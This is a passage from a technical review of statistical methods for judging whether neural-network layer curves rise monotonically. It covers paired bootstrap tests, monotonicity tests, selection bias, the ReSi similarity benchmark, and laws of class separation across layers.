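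A p-value computed from the 17 scores would only test the hypothesis that the order of the layers is irrelevant, which nobody believes. If the scores were in random order, the chance of at most one pair being out of order would be 17/17!, or about 5 in 10¹⁴. But each layer computes its output from the previous one, so neighbouring scores are similar and don't count as independent observations.

This also applies to the p-values below 0.001 that Chen and colleagues report for the trends in authors, titles and DOIs. A random walk has no real trend, because each value is the previous one plus an unbiased random change, but over 64 steps its rank correlation with time is often 0.6 or stronger, positive or negative. τ and ρ are useful for describing a layer curve, but their standard p-values are not useful for testing whether it has a trend.

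### Why the tests must be paired

Researchers normally score all layers on the same test examples. An easy image tends to be easy at most layers, so a sample with many easy images raises all the scores together. Much of this effect cancels out when one layer's score is subtracted from another's. A test that treats the two scores as coming from separate samples ignores this cancellation.

Suppose two layers reach 80.0% and 80.5% on the same 10,000 examples. Treated as separate samples, the difference has a standard error of 0.56 points, so a gap of half a point looks like noise. Now suppose that exactly one of the two probes is right on 250 examples, with 150 of these in favour of the later layer and 100 in favour of the earlier one. The difference is the same, but its standard error is now

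√(250 − 50² / 10,000) / 10,000 = 0.0016, or 0.16 points,

so the difference is 3.2 standard errors. In general, if q is the share of examples on which exactly one probe is right, d the difference in accuracy and N the number of examples,

standard error = √((q − d²) / N).

A paired bootstrap does the same for a whole curve and for any score. The experimenter saves a table with one row per test example and one column per layer, draws N rows at random with replacement, and recomputes the curve from those rows. Repeating the draw and recomputation a few thousand times gives an interval for each step, τ, or the last layer's lead.

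If the examples come in groups, a bootstrap should resample whole groups. Chen and colleagues treated each token as an example, although all tokens in a title share a label. They kept all references on one topic together when they split the data into training and test sets, and a bootstrap should likewise resample whole topics.

### Is the 0.01 reversal more than sampling error?

Answering this for ResNet-50 requires the number of validation images, the unrounded errors, and q, the fraction of images on which exactly one of the two probes was right. Alain and Bengio report none of these. But the probes were right on 24% and 23% of images, so q is at most 47%, and only if they were never right on the same image. A more plausible guess is 15%.

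| Validation images | Standard error if q = 15% | Standard error if q = 47% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.0039 | 0.0069 |
| 50,000 | 0.0017 | 0.0031 |

On ImageNet's full validation set of 50,000 images, a reversal of exactly 0.01 would be more than three standard errors even in the worst case. With 1,000 images, it would be less than one standard error.

Rounding adds further doubt. Errors reported as 0.76 and 0.77 could differ by almost nothing (0.7649 and 0.7651) or by almost 0.02 (0.7551 and 0.7749), so we can't tell from the published table whether the reversal is real. Even if the gap exceeds sampling error, it might disappear if someone retrained the probes or the network.

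### Testing whether every step rises

Economists have a similar problem when they sort investments by risk and ask whether average returns rise from each group to the next. They often compare only the top and bottom groups. Romano and Wolf (2013), in *Testing for monotonicity in expected asset returns*, give the example of expected returns of 1.0, 1.5, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.6. The last is higher than the first, so with enough data, comparing only those two would falsely confirm a strict rise, even though returns fall from the second group to the third.

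Patton and Timmermann proposed testing the smallest step instead, because if it is positive, all the steps are. Their null hypothesis, which the data must rule out, is that the curve is flat or falls throughout. This leaves out curves that rise in some places and fall in others. Romano and Wolf show that the test can wrongly indicate a strict rise for such curves with a probability close to one. Romano and Wolf's null hypothesis includes every curve that isn't strictly rising.

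The worst case under this broader null hypothesis is a curve in which one step is exactly zero and all the others are so large that they are certain to pass. Whether the curve passes then depends only on the flat step, so the usual one-sided threshold of 1.645 standard errors keeps the error rate at 5%. One therefore tests each step at the 5% level and claims a strict rise only if every step passes.

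This test rarely gives false positives, but it misses many real rises. If each of 16 rising steps had an independent 80% chance of passing, the whole curve would pass only 3% of the time. The ResNet-50 curve can't pass, regardless of the number of images, because one of its observed steps is negative.

Some earlier tests make monotonicity the null hypothesis. These tests are suitable for finding a fall, but both pairs of economists warn against treating a failure to reject as confirmation of monotonicity. With a small or noisy test set, they will often miss a real fall.

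### Multiple comparisons

A claim about all the steps, such as "every step rises", needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because extra steps only make the test harder to pass. A correction is needed for a claim about only some of them, such as "some step falls", because each extra step adds another chance of a false positive. With 16 independent tests at the 5% level, a flat curve would produce at least one false fall 56% of the time. Steps in a layer curve aren't independent, since neighbouring steps share a layer, but the risk is still large.

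The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 16 steps, this raises the threshold from 1.645 to 2.73 standard errors. With 50,000 images, the ResNet-50 reversal would exceed this threshold if the gap were exactly 0.01, but not if it were 0.004.

To show that the last layer is the best, one must show that it beats every other layer. To show that it is within one point of the best, one must show that no other layer leads it by a point or more. Neither claim needs a correction for multiple comparisons if every comparison has to pass at the 5% level. The claim that some earlier layer beats the last one does need a correction, because a single passing comparison would be enough to support it.

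The tolerance can change the result a lot. Batra and colleagues recorded both the best layer and the earliest layer within 0.01 of it. For models trained to fill in masked words, with mean pooling and classification tasks, the best layer was in the first third of the network in 30 of 56 curves, and the earliest layer within 0.01 of the best was in the first third in 49. The tolerance has to be small compared with the curve's total rise, or every layer will pass.

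### Repeating the experiment

Resampling test examples treats the probes and the network as fixed. Retraining the probes with different random seeds shows how much the fitting procedure matters. Retraining the network from new random weights shows whether the shape of the curve is typical of that architecture and training data or specific to one run, which retraining probes on a single network can't show.

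Three repetitions are common, but agreement among them is weak evidence. *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* (2026) points out that with three seeds, a sign test can't give a p-value below 0.125 one-sided or 0.25 two-sided, even if all three agree. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least five repetitions, all in agreement, for a one-sided test and six for a two-sided test.

The choice of what a bootstrap resamples matters for the same reason. Batra and colleagues tested a rule for choosing a layer without labels and found that it beat the last layer by an average of 1.20 points, with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 1.54. They calculated the interval from 383 combinations of model, dataset and settings, but these came from only 12 models and 8 datasets, so the interval is probably too narrow as a guide to new models.

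Page's trend test combines the curves of several networks. For each network, rank the layers from 1 for the lowest score upwards. Then add up each layer's ranks across the networks to get R_j, and compute

L = 1·R_1 + 2·R_2 + … + n·R_n.

Suppose three networks with four layers have the rankings 1, 2, 3, 4; 1, 3, 2, 4; and 1, 2, 4, 3. The rank sums are 3, 7, 9 and 11, so L = 3 + 14 + 27 + 44 = 88, out of a maximum of 90. Of the 24³ = 13,824 combinations of three rankings, 40 give an L of at least 88, so the p-value is 0.003. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, can calculate this exact p-value.

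The null hypothesis of Page's test is that all layers are equally good. The alternative is that the scores rise at least once and never fall, so a single rise can be enough for a significant result. In *The Page test is not a trend test*, Stadler (2017) simulated datasets with four repetitions of ten levels, in which the first level was always the lowest and the other nine were in random order. The test was significant at the 5% level in about half of these datasets, and in 88% when there were ten repetitions. In another simulation, the test was significant in 99% of cases even though the scores jumped after the third level and then fell at every remaining step.

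Layer curves that start from a constant embedding look like the first of these simulations. Anyone using Page's test should leave out the embedding layer and check whether the result still holds when the next layer or two are also left out.

### Why the best layer looks better than it is

Suppose a network has 24 equally good layers, and the measured accuracy of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The layer with the highest measured accuracy ranks first only by luck, and its error averages about +1.9 points, whereas the error of a layer chosen in advance, such as the last, averages zero. The top-ranked layer will therefore appear about 1.9 points better than the last layer on average, although the two are equally good. The last layer will rank first in only one experiment in 24, so a middle layer ranking first is weak evidence that it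 is better.

Testing all layers on the same examples reduces this selection bias, because errors that the layers share don't affect their ranking. If the errors of every pair of layers have a correlation of 0.75, the bias falls by half, to about one point.

Batra and colleagues report that the best layer beat the last one by 3.00 points on average over their 383 combinations. They chose the best layer using the same scores they used to measure its lead. Because the last layer is one of the candidates, this lead can never be negative, and sampling noise would make it positive on average even if all layers were equally good. Averaging over three seeds reduces this bias but does not remove it. Some of the 3.00 points must therefore be due to selection, but how many is hard to estimate without the sampling errors of the individual curves.

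The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and score it on another. In the example with 24 equal layers, the chosen layer's expected lead over the last layer is then zero. This also leaves only one comparison to test, so the test needs no correction for multiple comparisons. With little data, one can split the examples in half, choose a layer on each half, score it on the other half, and average the two results.

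The position of the peak is also uncertain, and Chen and colleagues give bootstrap intervals for it. In four of their five fields the intervals don't overlap, but the interval for publication venue runs from layer 4 to layer 48. That curve is almost flat, so naming a single best layer would be misleading.

### Averaging over tasks

Different tasks can have differently shaped curves in the same kind of network. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) trained probes on image classifiers for two concepts. Accuracy rose with depth for snakes, which are among the classes that the networks had learned to recognise. For boundaries between finely and coarsely textured regions, it was highest in the intermediate layers. Averaging such curves can hide a peak or create one:

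| Curve | Accuracy by layer (%) |
|---|---|
| Task 1 | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 |
| Task 2 | 70, 75, 80, 75, 70 |
| Average of tasks 1 and 2 | 60, 67.5, 75, 77.5, 80 |
| Task 3 | 50, 70, 80, 80, 80 |
| Task 4 | 80, 80, 80, 70, 50 |
| Average of tasks 3 and 4 | 65, 75, 80, 75, 65 |

The first average rises at every step even though task 2 peaks in the middle. The second average peaks in the middle even though task 3 never falls and task 4 never rises. It is therefore better to test each task separately and report how many curves satisfy the claim.

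Averaging over networks can cause the same problem. Zeng and Wang convert each model's layers to relative depths, interpolate its curve at 50 points and average across models. If the models peak at different relative depths, the average can turn several sharp peaks into one broad plateau. Interpolation also adds no evidence beyond the original layers, so the 50 points shouldn't count as 50 measurements in a test.

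### A procedure

1. Before looking at the scores, write down which claim is being tested, which layers are included and, if relevant, the tolerance. Leave out a constant embedding, and treat a final layer that alone has been normalised as a separate point.
2. Divide the examples into a training set, a selection set and a test set. Keep related examples, such as passages from the same document, in the same set.
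3. Train the probes with several seeds, tuning any penalty on the selection set. Save the result for every test example at every layer.
4. Plot the curve for each task, with paired bootstrap intervals for the steps between layers. Separate intervals for each layer's score are a poor guide to whether two layers differ.
5. Report the share of rising steps, τ, the isotonic residual and the total downward movement, with unrounded scores and the number of test examples.
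6. Apply the test that matches the claim:

| Claim | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Every step rises | Each step is significantly above zero at the 5% level |
| The trend rises | The paired bootstrap interval for τ is above zero, with and without the first few layers |
| The last layer is best | It significantly beats each other layer at the 5% level |
| The last layer is within a tolerance of the best | Each other layer's lead over it is significantly below the tolerance at the 5% level |
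| Some step falls | At least one fall is significant after correction |
| Some earlier layer beats the last | The layer chosen on the selection set significantly beats the last layer on the test set |

7. Repeat the analysis on at least five or six separately trained networks if the claim is about an architecture. If only one trained network exists, as with most large language models, limit the claim to that network.
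8. If the data establish neither a rise at every step nor a fall at any step, report the result as undecided and give the largest fall that the intervals still allow.

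## Testing whether layers grow less alike with distance

The layer monotonicity test in the ReSi benchmark evaluates similarity measures by whether they assign lower similarity to layers that are further apart. Klabunde and colleagues express this expectation as an inequality between pairs of layers and count how often each measure satisfies it.

### The inequality and its two scores

Let m(i, l) be the similarity between layers i and l, with higher values for more similar layers. For all layers with i ≤ j < k ≤ l, the test requires

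m(i, l) ≤ m(j, k).

Under the inequality, a pair of layers must be no more similar than any pair it encloses. For example, layers 2 and 7 must be no more similar than layers 3 and 5, which lie between them. The inequality does not apply to layers 1 and 2 versus layers 5 and 9, because neither pair encloses the other.

The conformity rate is the share of these inequalities that hold. Klabunde and colleagues also report Spearman's rank correlation between similarity and the distance j − i, with the sign set so that higher is better. They compute this correlation over all pairs, so uneven steps between layers lower it. If four layers sit at positions 0, 10, 11 and 13 on a line, widening a pair always increases the distance between its layers on the line, so the conformity rate is 100%. But layers 1 and 2 are 10 units apart while layers 2 and 4 are 3 apart, which lowers the Spearman score to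 0.77.

With three layers, the test has only two real requirements: layers 1 and 3 may not be more similar than layers 1 and 2, or than layers 2 and 3. The condition i ≤ j < k ≤ l also lets the outer and inner pair be the same, and such a comparison always passes. Suppose a measure returns 0.9 for layers 1 and 2, 0.6 for layers 2 and 3, and 0.7 for layers 1 and 3:

| Outer pair | Inner pair | Inequality | Result |
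|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 0.7 ≤ 0.9 | Holds |
| 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 0.7 ≤ 0.6 | Fails |
| 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0.9 ≤ 0.9 | Holds automatically |
| 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 0.6 ≤ 0.6 | Holds automatically |
| 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 0.7 ≤ 0.7 | Holds automatically |

The conformity rate is 80% with self-comparisons and 50% without them. Self-comparisons make up a smaller share of all comparisons as networks get deeper, falling from 60% with three layers to 21% with six and 6% with thirteen.

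The benchmark seems to leave out self-comparisons, judging by the published scores. One measure has a conformity rate of 0.20 on ResNet18, an image network from which the benchmark takes six layers, and no measure could score below 0.21 there if self-comparisons counted. Without them, a measure that returned random numbers would score about 0.5, so a measure must score above that to do better than chance.

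The Spearman scores can't follow the stated definition exactly. Many pairs of layers are equally far apart, and these ties cap the correlation at 0.95 for five layers and 0.99 for thirteen, unless the similarities have the same ties. Yet many published scores are 1.00, including some for five-layer networks. Perhaps the benchmark correlates similarity with distance separately for each starting layer and averages the results.

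Ties between similarities also affect the conformity rate, because a tie satisfies the inequality. The uniformity difference, for example, has a perfect conformity rate but an undefined Spearman score on two image transformers, as would a measure that returned the same number for every pair of layers.

### What the measures compare

Most of the 24 measures belong to a few families. R and R′ are the representation matrices of two layers, with one row per example.

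| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Centered kernel alignment (CKA) | Inner products between all pairs of examples | Rotation and overall scale |
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | The ranking of example pairs from most to least alike | How large the differences between pairs are |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | The mismatch left after rotating one matrix onto the other | Rotation, shift and overall scale |
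| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | Correlations between the best-matched weighted sums of columns | Any invertible linear map |
| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | Each example's ten nearest neighbours | All other examples, and the distances |

CKA and RSA can compare layers of different widths because they turn each layer into an N × N table of similarities between examples. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* notes that such a table leaves out the roles of individual neurons, so researchers can compare a brain area directly with a layer of a model. Neighbour overlap needs only a list of neighbours for each example.

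With centred columns and the linear kernel that the benchmark uses, CKA is

CKA = ‖RᵀR′‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ · ‖R′ᵀR′‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Directions with a lot of variance dominate these sums, so CKA can miss a change in a direction with little variance.

Procrustes analysis centres both matrices, scales them to the same norm, and then finds the rotation Q that minimises ‖RQ − R′‖. If one layer is narrower, the calculation is equivalent to padding its matrix with columns of zeros.

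CCA finds a weighted sum of R's columns and a weighted sum of R′'s columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds more pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there are as many pairs as columns in the narrower layer. Plain CCA gives a barely used direction as much influence as a dominant one. It also fails when there are at least as many columns as examples, because it can then find perfect correlations between unrelated matrices. The benchmark tests two variants. SVCCA first discards the low-variance components, keeping 99% of the variance, and then averages the correlations. PWCCA weights each correlation in the average by its importance to the first layer.

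Two less familiar measures are useful for interpreting the results. GULP measures how differently linear regressions trained on the two layers would predict. Klabunde and colleagues set its ridge penalty to zero, which reduces it to

GULP² = D + D′ − 2 Σ ρ²,

where D and D′ are the widths and the ρ are the canonical correlations. The eigenspace overlap score (EOS) is Σ ρ² divided by the larger width, apart from a difference in centring. For layers of equal width, the two should therefore rank pairs of layers in nearly the same order.

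### The networks

The benchmark applies the test to three groups of networks:

- Graph networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Klabunde and colleagues trained these specially with five inner layers, because their usual versions had too few to compare.
- Language models fine-tuned on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, and MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. BERT and its variant ALBERT contribute 12 blocks plus the embedding layer. SmolLM2 is a decoder-only model with 1.7 billion parameters.
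- Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 or on 100 ImageNet classes. These are three ResNets, two VGGs (older convolutional networks without skip connections) and two vision transformers.

To control for skip connections, Klabunde and colleagues read the transformers and ResNets only after complete blocks.

For convolutional networks, the benchmark uses only the final six layers and shrinks each grid to 7 × 7. It treats every grid position of every channel as a column, so a layer with 512 channels has 25,088 columns for only 5,000 ImageNet images. For measures that can't handle so many columns, it instead treats grid positions as extra examples and keeps every 49th row. The layer just before the classifier has no grid, so when the benchmark compares it with another layer, it averages that layer over its grid positions.

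The inner pair in an inequality can therefore be measured on grids while the outer pair is measured on averages. If the last of the six layers is the one without a grid, this affects 20 of the 55 comparisons. Klabunde and colleagues call the resampling suboptimal and attribute it to the limits of the measures.

### Results

Each cell gives the conformity rate, then the Spearman score. The BERT models are those fine-tuned on SST2.

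| Measure | BERT, special token | BERT, mean over tokens | ResNet18, ImageNet | ResNet18, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.82, 0.11 | 0.88, 0.02 |
| SVCCA | 0.88, 0.64 | 0.95, 0.93 | 0.72, 0.20 | 0.53, −0.28 |
| Procrustes | 0.98, 0.99 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.85, 0.55 | 0.80, 0.22 |
| CKA | 0.98, 0.96 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.93, 0.87 | 0.65, 0.07 |
| RSA | 0.95, 0.96 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.95, 0.97 | 0.65, 0.07 |
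| Neighbour overlap | 0.94, 0.96 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.85, 0.55 | 0.85, 0.55 |
| EOS | 0.91, 0.92 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.90, 0.88 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| GULP | 0.78, 0.45 | 0.97, 0.98 | 0.70, 0.53 | 0.80, 0.65 |

PWCCA orders BERT's layers perfectly, but its Spearman score on ResNet18 is close to zero. The low score may be due to PWCCA rather than the network, because PWCCA is numerically unstable and often fails to return a value. In six of the benchmark's settings, it has a conformity rate of 1.00 but an undefined Spearman score, so some of its perfect rates may be based on few valid comparisons.

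Small differences in conformity rate between measures mean little. Procrustes and a related measure, the angular shape metric, depend on the same quantity, so they should rank all pairs identically. But their conformity rates on ALBERT differ by 0.02, presumably because of rounding.

Conformity rates vary much more across measures for some networks than for others. On the larger vision transformer, trained on ImageNet, 22 of the 24 measures have a rate of 1.00, although one of these is the uniformity difference with its apparent ties. On ResNet18 with the same images, no measure reaches 1.00 and the rates run from 0.20 to 0.99. Among the graph networks, most measures reach 1.00 for GraphSAGE on the Cora citation graph, but for GAT on a graph of Flickr images, CKA has a rate of 0.59 and neighbour overlap 0.96.

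The ordering also appears in SmolLM2, a decoder model, so it isn't specific to encoder models like BERT. Procrustes scores 0.97 on MNLI and 0.95 on SST2, and CKA scores 0.95 and 0.93. EOS is less consistent, scoring 0.93 on MNLI and 0.59 on SST2.

ALBERT uses the same weights in all 12 blocks, yet with mean pooling, CKA and Procrustes have conformity rates of at least 0.99 on it. Layers can thus grow steadily less alike with distance even if they all perform the same operation. A process that moves half the remaining distance to a fixed point at each step would also pass the test.

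### GULP's low score on BERT

The readout probably explains much of GULP's low Spearman score of 0.45 on BERT, so the score isn't clear evidence that the measure fails. At the embedding layer, BERT's special token has the same vector for every input, so that layer's matrix contains only zeros after centring. GULP then has to invert a covariance matrix of zeros, while CKA and Procrustes have to divide by zero. The results for all three depend on rounding errors or on how the code handles such cases.

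Of the 1,287 comparisons between different pairs of BERT's layers, 352 (27%) involve the embedding layer. A measure that happened to return its lowest value for every pair with that layer would automatically pass all 352, while one that returned noise would fail many of them.

Averaging over tokens raises GULP's Spearman score to 0.98. EOS, which should give nearly the same ranking as GULP, already scored 0.92 with the special token. Averaging changes the vectors at every layer, so it doesn't isolate the cause of GULP's lower score with the special token, but repeating the special-token test without the embedding layer would.

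### Whether the measure or the network is at fault

When a measure fails on a network, the test alone can't show whether the measure is poor or the network's layers don't follow the assumed order. The layers may not follow that order even when only the outputs of complete blocks are compared, because a later block can undo an earlier block's change. For example, if block 2 adds a vector to the residual stream and block 3 subtracts it, the outputs of blocks 1 and 3 are identical. An accurate measure would give these two outputs maximum similarity and therefore score lower on the test.

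The ResNet18 results show how hard it is to tell whether a low score comes from the measure or the network. On ImageNet, RSA's Spearman score is 0.97 and CKA's is 0.87. On CIFAR-100, both fall to 0.07, while EOS rises from 0.88 to 1.00. All the measures were applied to the same ten networks for each dataset, so at least some properties of the CIFAR-100 networks must change steadily with depth.

The measures could all be right. CKA gives most weight to directions with high variance, while EOS counts every direction in use equally. The high-variance directions might return to an earlier arrangement while the full set of directions drifts steadily. Giving CKA a lower score for this would assume that similarity means what EOS measures. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of test is only as valid as its assumption about the representations, and that they can't fully control what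 a network learns.

Agreement between very different measures is the best evidence that a network follows the assumed order. The larger vision transformer has this evidence, but the ResNets don't. Another option is to construct a sequence with a known order by taking one representation matrix and adding a little independent noise at each of several steps. If a measure failed to recover that order, the failure would count against the measure.

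Passing the test is also weak evidence that a measure is good. The magnitude difference compares only the length of the average vector at each layer. It ignores how the examples are arranged, so it can't distinguish two unrelated representations whose average vectors have the same length. It still scores 1.00 on the larger vision transformer. Any quantity that grows steadily with depth will order the layers correctly.

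### Matching layers between networks

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced CKA and tested similarity measures on several networks with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds. They argued that a good measure should give each layer of one network its highest similarity score with the corresponding layer of another.

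This test assumes that layers at the same depth do the same job in each network, but not that similarity falls with distance. A network that backtracks can therefore pass if it backtracks in the same way for every seed. The assumption about depth could fail if one network completes a step a block earlier than another. Matching is also difficult when neighbouring layers are almost identical, although such layers still satisfy the inequality if they stay in order.

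The matching test is harder to pass by luck than the distance test. With L layers, random guessing would match a layer correctly 1/L of the time, or about 8% for 13 layers, compared with 50% for each comparison in the distance test. But the magnitude difference could also pass the matching test if the length of the average vector at each depth were similar across seeds.

*sim metric*, the code for another benchmark of similarity measures, takes both network representations and accuracy scores as input. Its first experiment varies the random seed and the layer. Such a benchmark can test whether layers with low similarity scores also differ in how well they support a task.

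### Similarity and task information

The test uses no labels, so replacing sentiment labels with sentence-length labels does not change a trained network's conformity rate, although it may move the peak of the layer curve from a late layer to an early one.

A layer can also lose a task completely without looking much different. Suppose its representation has 100 independent directions with equal variance, and a balanced label depends only on the sign of one of them. A linear probe can classify every example correctly. If the next layer deletes that direction and leaves the others alone, the probe falls to chance, but the CKA between the two layers is

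99 / √(100 × 99) = 0.995.

According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a linear decoder shows a single projection of the representation's geometry, whereas the full table of distances between examples, measured after equalising the noise, captures what any linear projection could show. A similarity measure reduces the comparison of two such tables to one number, which can hide a change in the one projection that matters for a task.

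An untrained residual network may well pass the test too. If each block adds a vector at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two layers is the sum of the squared lengths of the vectors added between them. The raw distance therefore grows with every block, even if the added vectors are random.

The benchmark's accuracy test gives some direct evidence on the connection with performance. Klabunde and colleagues took pairs of networks trained with different seeds and correlated the similarity of their final layers with their difference in accuracy. With BERT on MNLI, PWCCA and RSA both have Spearman scores of 1.00 for layer order, but only 0.01 and 0.00 for accuracy. SVCCA has the highest accuracy score, 0.32, but a lower layer-order score, 0.91. The test covers only final layers, and networks trained in the same way may differ little in accuracy,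 which would make any correlation hard to detect. Still, a measure's success at ordering layers did not predict here whether it could detect differences in task performance.

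## Scores on the task the network was trained for

Probe performance improves most reliably from layer to layer when the probe predicts what the network was trained to predict, as in Alain and Bengio's nearly monotone curves for image classifiers. Later studies of classifiers often measured how tightly each class clusters instead of using probes. Some of them found that the clusters tighten from layer to layer according to a simple formula.

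### The law of data separation

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, compared two kinds of scatter at each layer. The within-class matrix SS_w is the covariance of examples around their own class's average. The between-class matrix SS_b is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average. Their measure, the separation fuzziness, is

D = Tr(SS_w SS_b⁺).

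Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries, and SS_b⁺ is a pseudo-inverse, which inverts SS_b only in directions where the class averages differ. With two classes there is one such direction, and D is the within-class variance along it divided by the between-class variance. A lower D means better separation.

He and Su found that the fuzziness of the training data after l layers is roughly

D_l ≈ ρ^l D_0,

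where D_0 is the fuzziness of the raw input and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. In a 20-layer feed-forward network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, ρ was 0.818. Each layer therefore removed about 18% of the remaining fuzziness, which halved every ln 2 / ln(1/0.818) = 3.45 layers. After 19 layers, 0.818¹⁹, or about 2%, was left.

Most of the experiments were small, typically using networks with 100 units per layer, trained on 1,000 images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, for 600 passes through the data. For each optimiser, He and Su tried five or seven learning rates and kept the network that followed the law best. The results therefore show that training can produce equal steps, but not how often it does. On test images, they found only a "fuzzy version" of the law.

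The law also fails, or becomes unclear, under several conditions:

- Before training, fuzziness may increase with depth. Early in training, the lower layers improve faster than the upper ones. In the 20-layer network, the equal steps appeared at around the hundredth pass.
- Without batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output across a batch of examples, the law is often unclear even if the network trains well.
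- In small residual networks, the law holds from block to block but not from layer to layer. It is less clear in the deeper ResNet18.
- In BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the law doesn't appear with either the special token or the mean over tokens.

He and Su's main evidence for equal steps is the Pearson correlation between log D and depth, which was −0.997 or stronger in their first nine networks. But smooth curves that move in one direction tend to give strong correlations even when their steps are unequal. If the steps grew steadily from zero, making the curve a parabola, the correlation would still be about −0.97.

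He and Su trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one half at a time, keeping the other half frozen. The correlation was −0.971, compared with −0.997 after ordinary training, and they count this small difference as a violation of the law. Test accuracy was also lower, at 19.67% compared with 23.85%, which they take as a sign that equal steps are associated with better performance on new data. But this is only one pair of networks, both of which perform poorly, and freezing could have separately lowered accuracy and made the steps less equal.

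### Classes that keep tightening after accuracy levels off

Late in training, a classifier's last layer often shows neural collapse, in which the examples of each class gather around a single point and these points spread out evenly. In *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023) looked for the same pattern in earlier layers. They called a layer collapsed if differences within classes made up less than about 20% of the total variance, a threshold they chose from their experiments.

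In experiments with fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on four image datasets, every layer after a certain point stayed below the threshold. From that point on, assigning each image to the nearest class average was about as accurate as using the whole network, so an accuracy curve would level off there. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* extends the finding to networks that predict numbers instead of classes, where collapse also begins before the last layer.

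Clusters can also tighten without any gain for a linear probe. Suppose two equally common classes have averages of −1 and +1 on one axis. Within each class, the examples follow a normal distribution with a variance of 0.04 along that axis and 4 along a second one. Each layer halves the second coordinate and leaves the first alone. Let C be the total within-class variance divided by the total between-class variance:

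| Measure | Input | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4.04 | 1.04 | 0.29 |
| Separation fuzziness D | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Best accuracy of a linear probe | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

C falls by 93%, while the other two measures don't change. D and the probe don't depend on the second axis because the class averages don't differ along it.

### What the theory proves

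Wang, Li and colleagues proved that C shrinks by a steady factor in deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. Their paper, *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023), gives upper and lower bounds on the change at each layer, which for large classes amount to roughly

C_{l+1} / C_l ≈ ε² / n^(1/L).

Here n is the number of training examples per class, L is the number of layers, and ε is the strength of the weight directions that training leaves weak. With ε = 0.3, 100 examples per class and six layers, the ratio is 0.09 / 2.15 = 0.042, so each layer divides C by about 24.

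The proof assumes the following:

- The input has at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, and the examples have almost equal lengths and lie almost at right angles to each other.
- The network fits the training labels exactly, using the smallest overall linear map that can do so.
- The weights of neighbouring layers are balanced, meaning W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} = W_l W_lᵀ, with a small error allowed at the last layer.
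- In each layer before the last, all but 2K of the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches each direction, are close to ε. K is the number of classes.

Under the first assumption, a linear classifier on the raw input can already separate the training examples perfectly, so linear separability cannot improve with depth. The theorem shows that clusters tighten at every layer, but it doesn't show that a linear probe's accuracy rises. Wang and colleagues prove only that a lower bound on the angles between classes rises with depth, so the angles themselves could shrink at some layers.

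The assumptions about the weights are derived from gradient descent only in a special case, with exactly perpendicular inputs of unit length, specially chosen starting weights and infinitely small training steps. The theorem also requires the starting weights to be very small, with a scale below 0.01 for six layers, a width of 1,000 and ten classes of 100 examples each. The experiments used a scale of 0.3 and C still stayed close to the predicted bounds, so the pattern seems to hold well beyond the conditions of the proof.

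To connect the theorem to ordinary classifiers, Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10 and a second network whose last five layers were linear. In both, a linear probe reached almost perfect training accuracy after the first few layers, while C kept falling in later layers. This suggests that early nonlinear layers make the classes separable and later layers mainly compress them. But high training accuracy is easier to reach than high held-out accuracy, especially with wide layers.

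The theorem uses a different measure from He and Su's law, so it doesn't directly explain their equal steps in D, which remain an empirical fit. He and Su note that linear transformations leave D roughly unchanged, so they consider nonlinearity essential to their law.

### Unequal steps and reversals

Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, write that "just as many networks" break the law as follow it. They plotted log C against depth while varying the activation function and the amount of noise in training. With strong nonlinearity and little noise, the later layers did most of the separating. More noise made the layers contribute more equally, and with still more, the early layers did most of the separating. Noise from wrong labels, dropout, a higher learning rate or smaller batches had much the same effect.

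Their explanation is a mechanical analogy. A row of blocks joined by springs is fixed at one end, and the training loss pulls on the other. Each spring's extension represents how much separation one layer contributes. Friction, which stands for nonlinearity, absorbs some of the pull at each block, so the springs near the input stretch least. Each spring ends up μ/k longer than the one before it, where μ is the friction and k is the stiffness. Shaking the chain reduces the effective friction and evens out the springs. Friction can also be stronger against backward movement, and then enough shaking makes the early springs the longest.

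The analogy reproduces the measured curves well, but Shi and colleagues don't derive it from the equations of a network. They also found that test accuracy on handwritten digits, averaged over ten runs for each setting, was highest where the steps were roughly equal. This is better evidence than He and Su's single pair for a link between equal steps and generalisation, although the training settings could still affect both.

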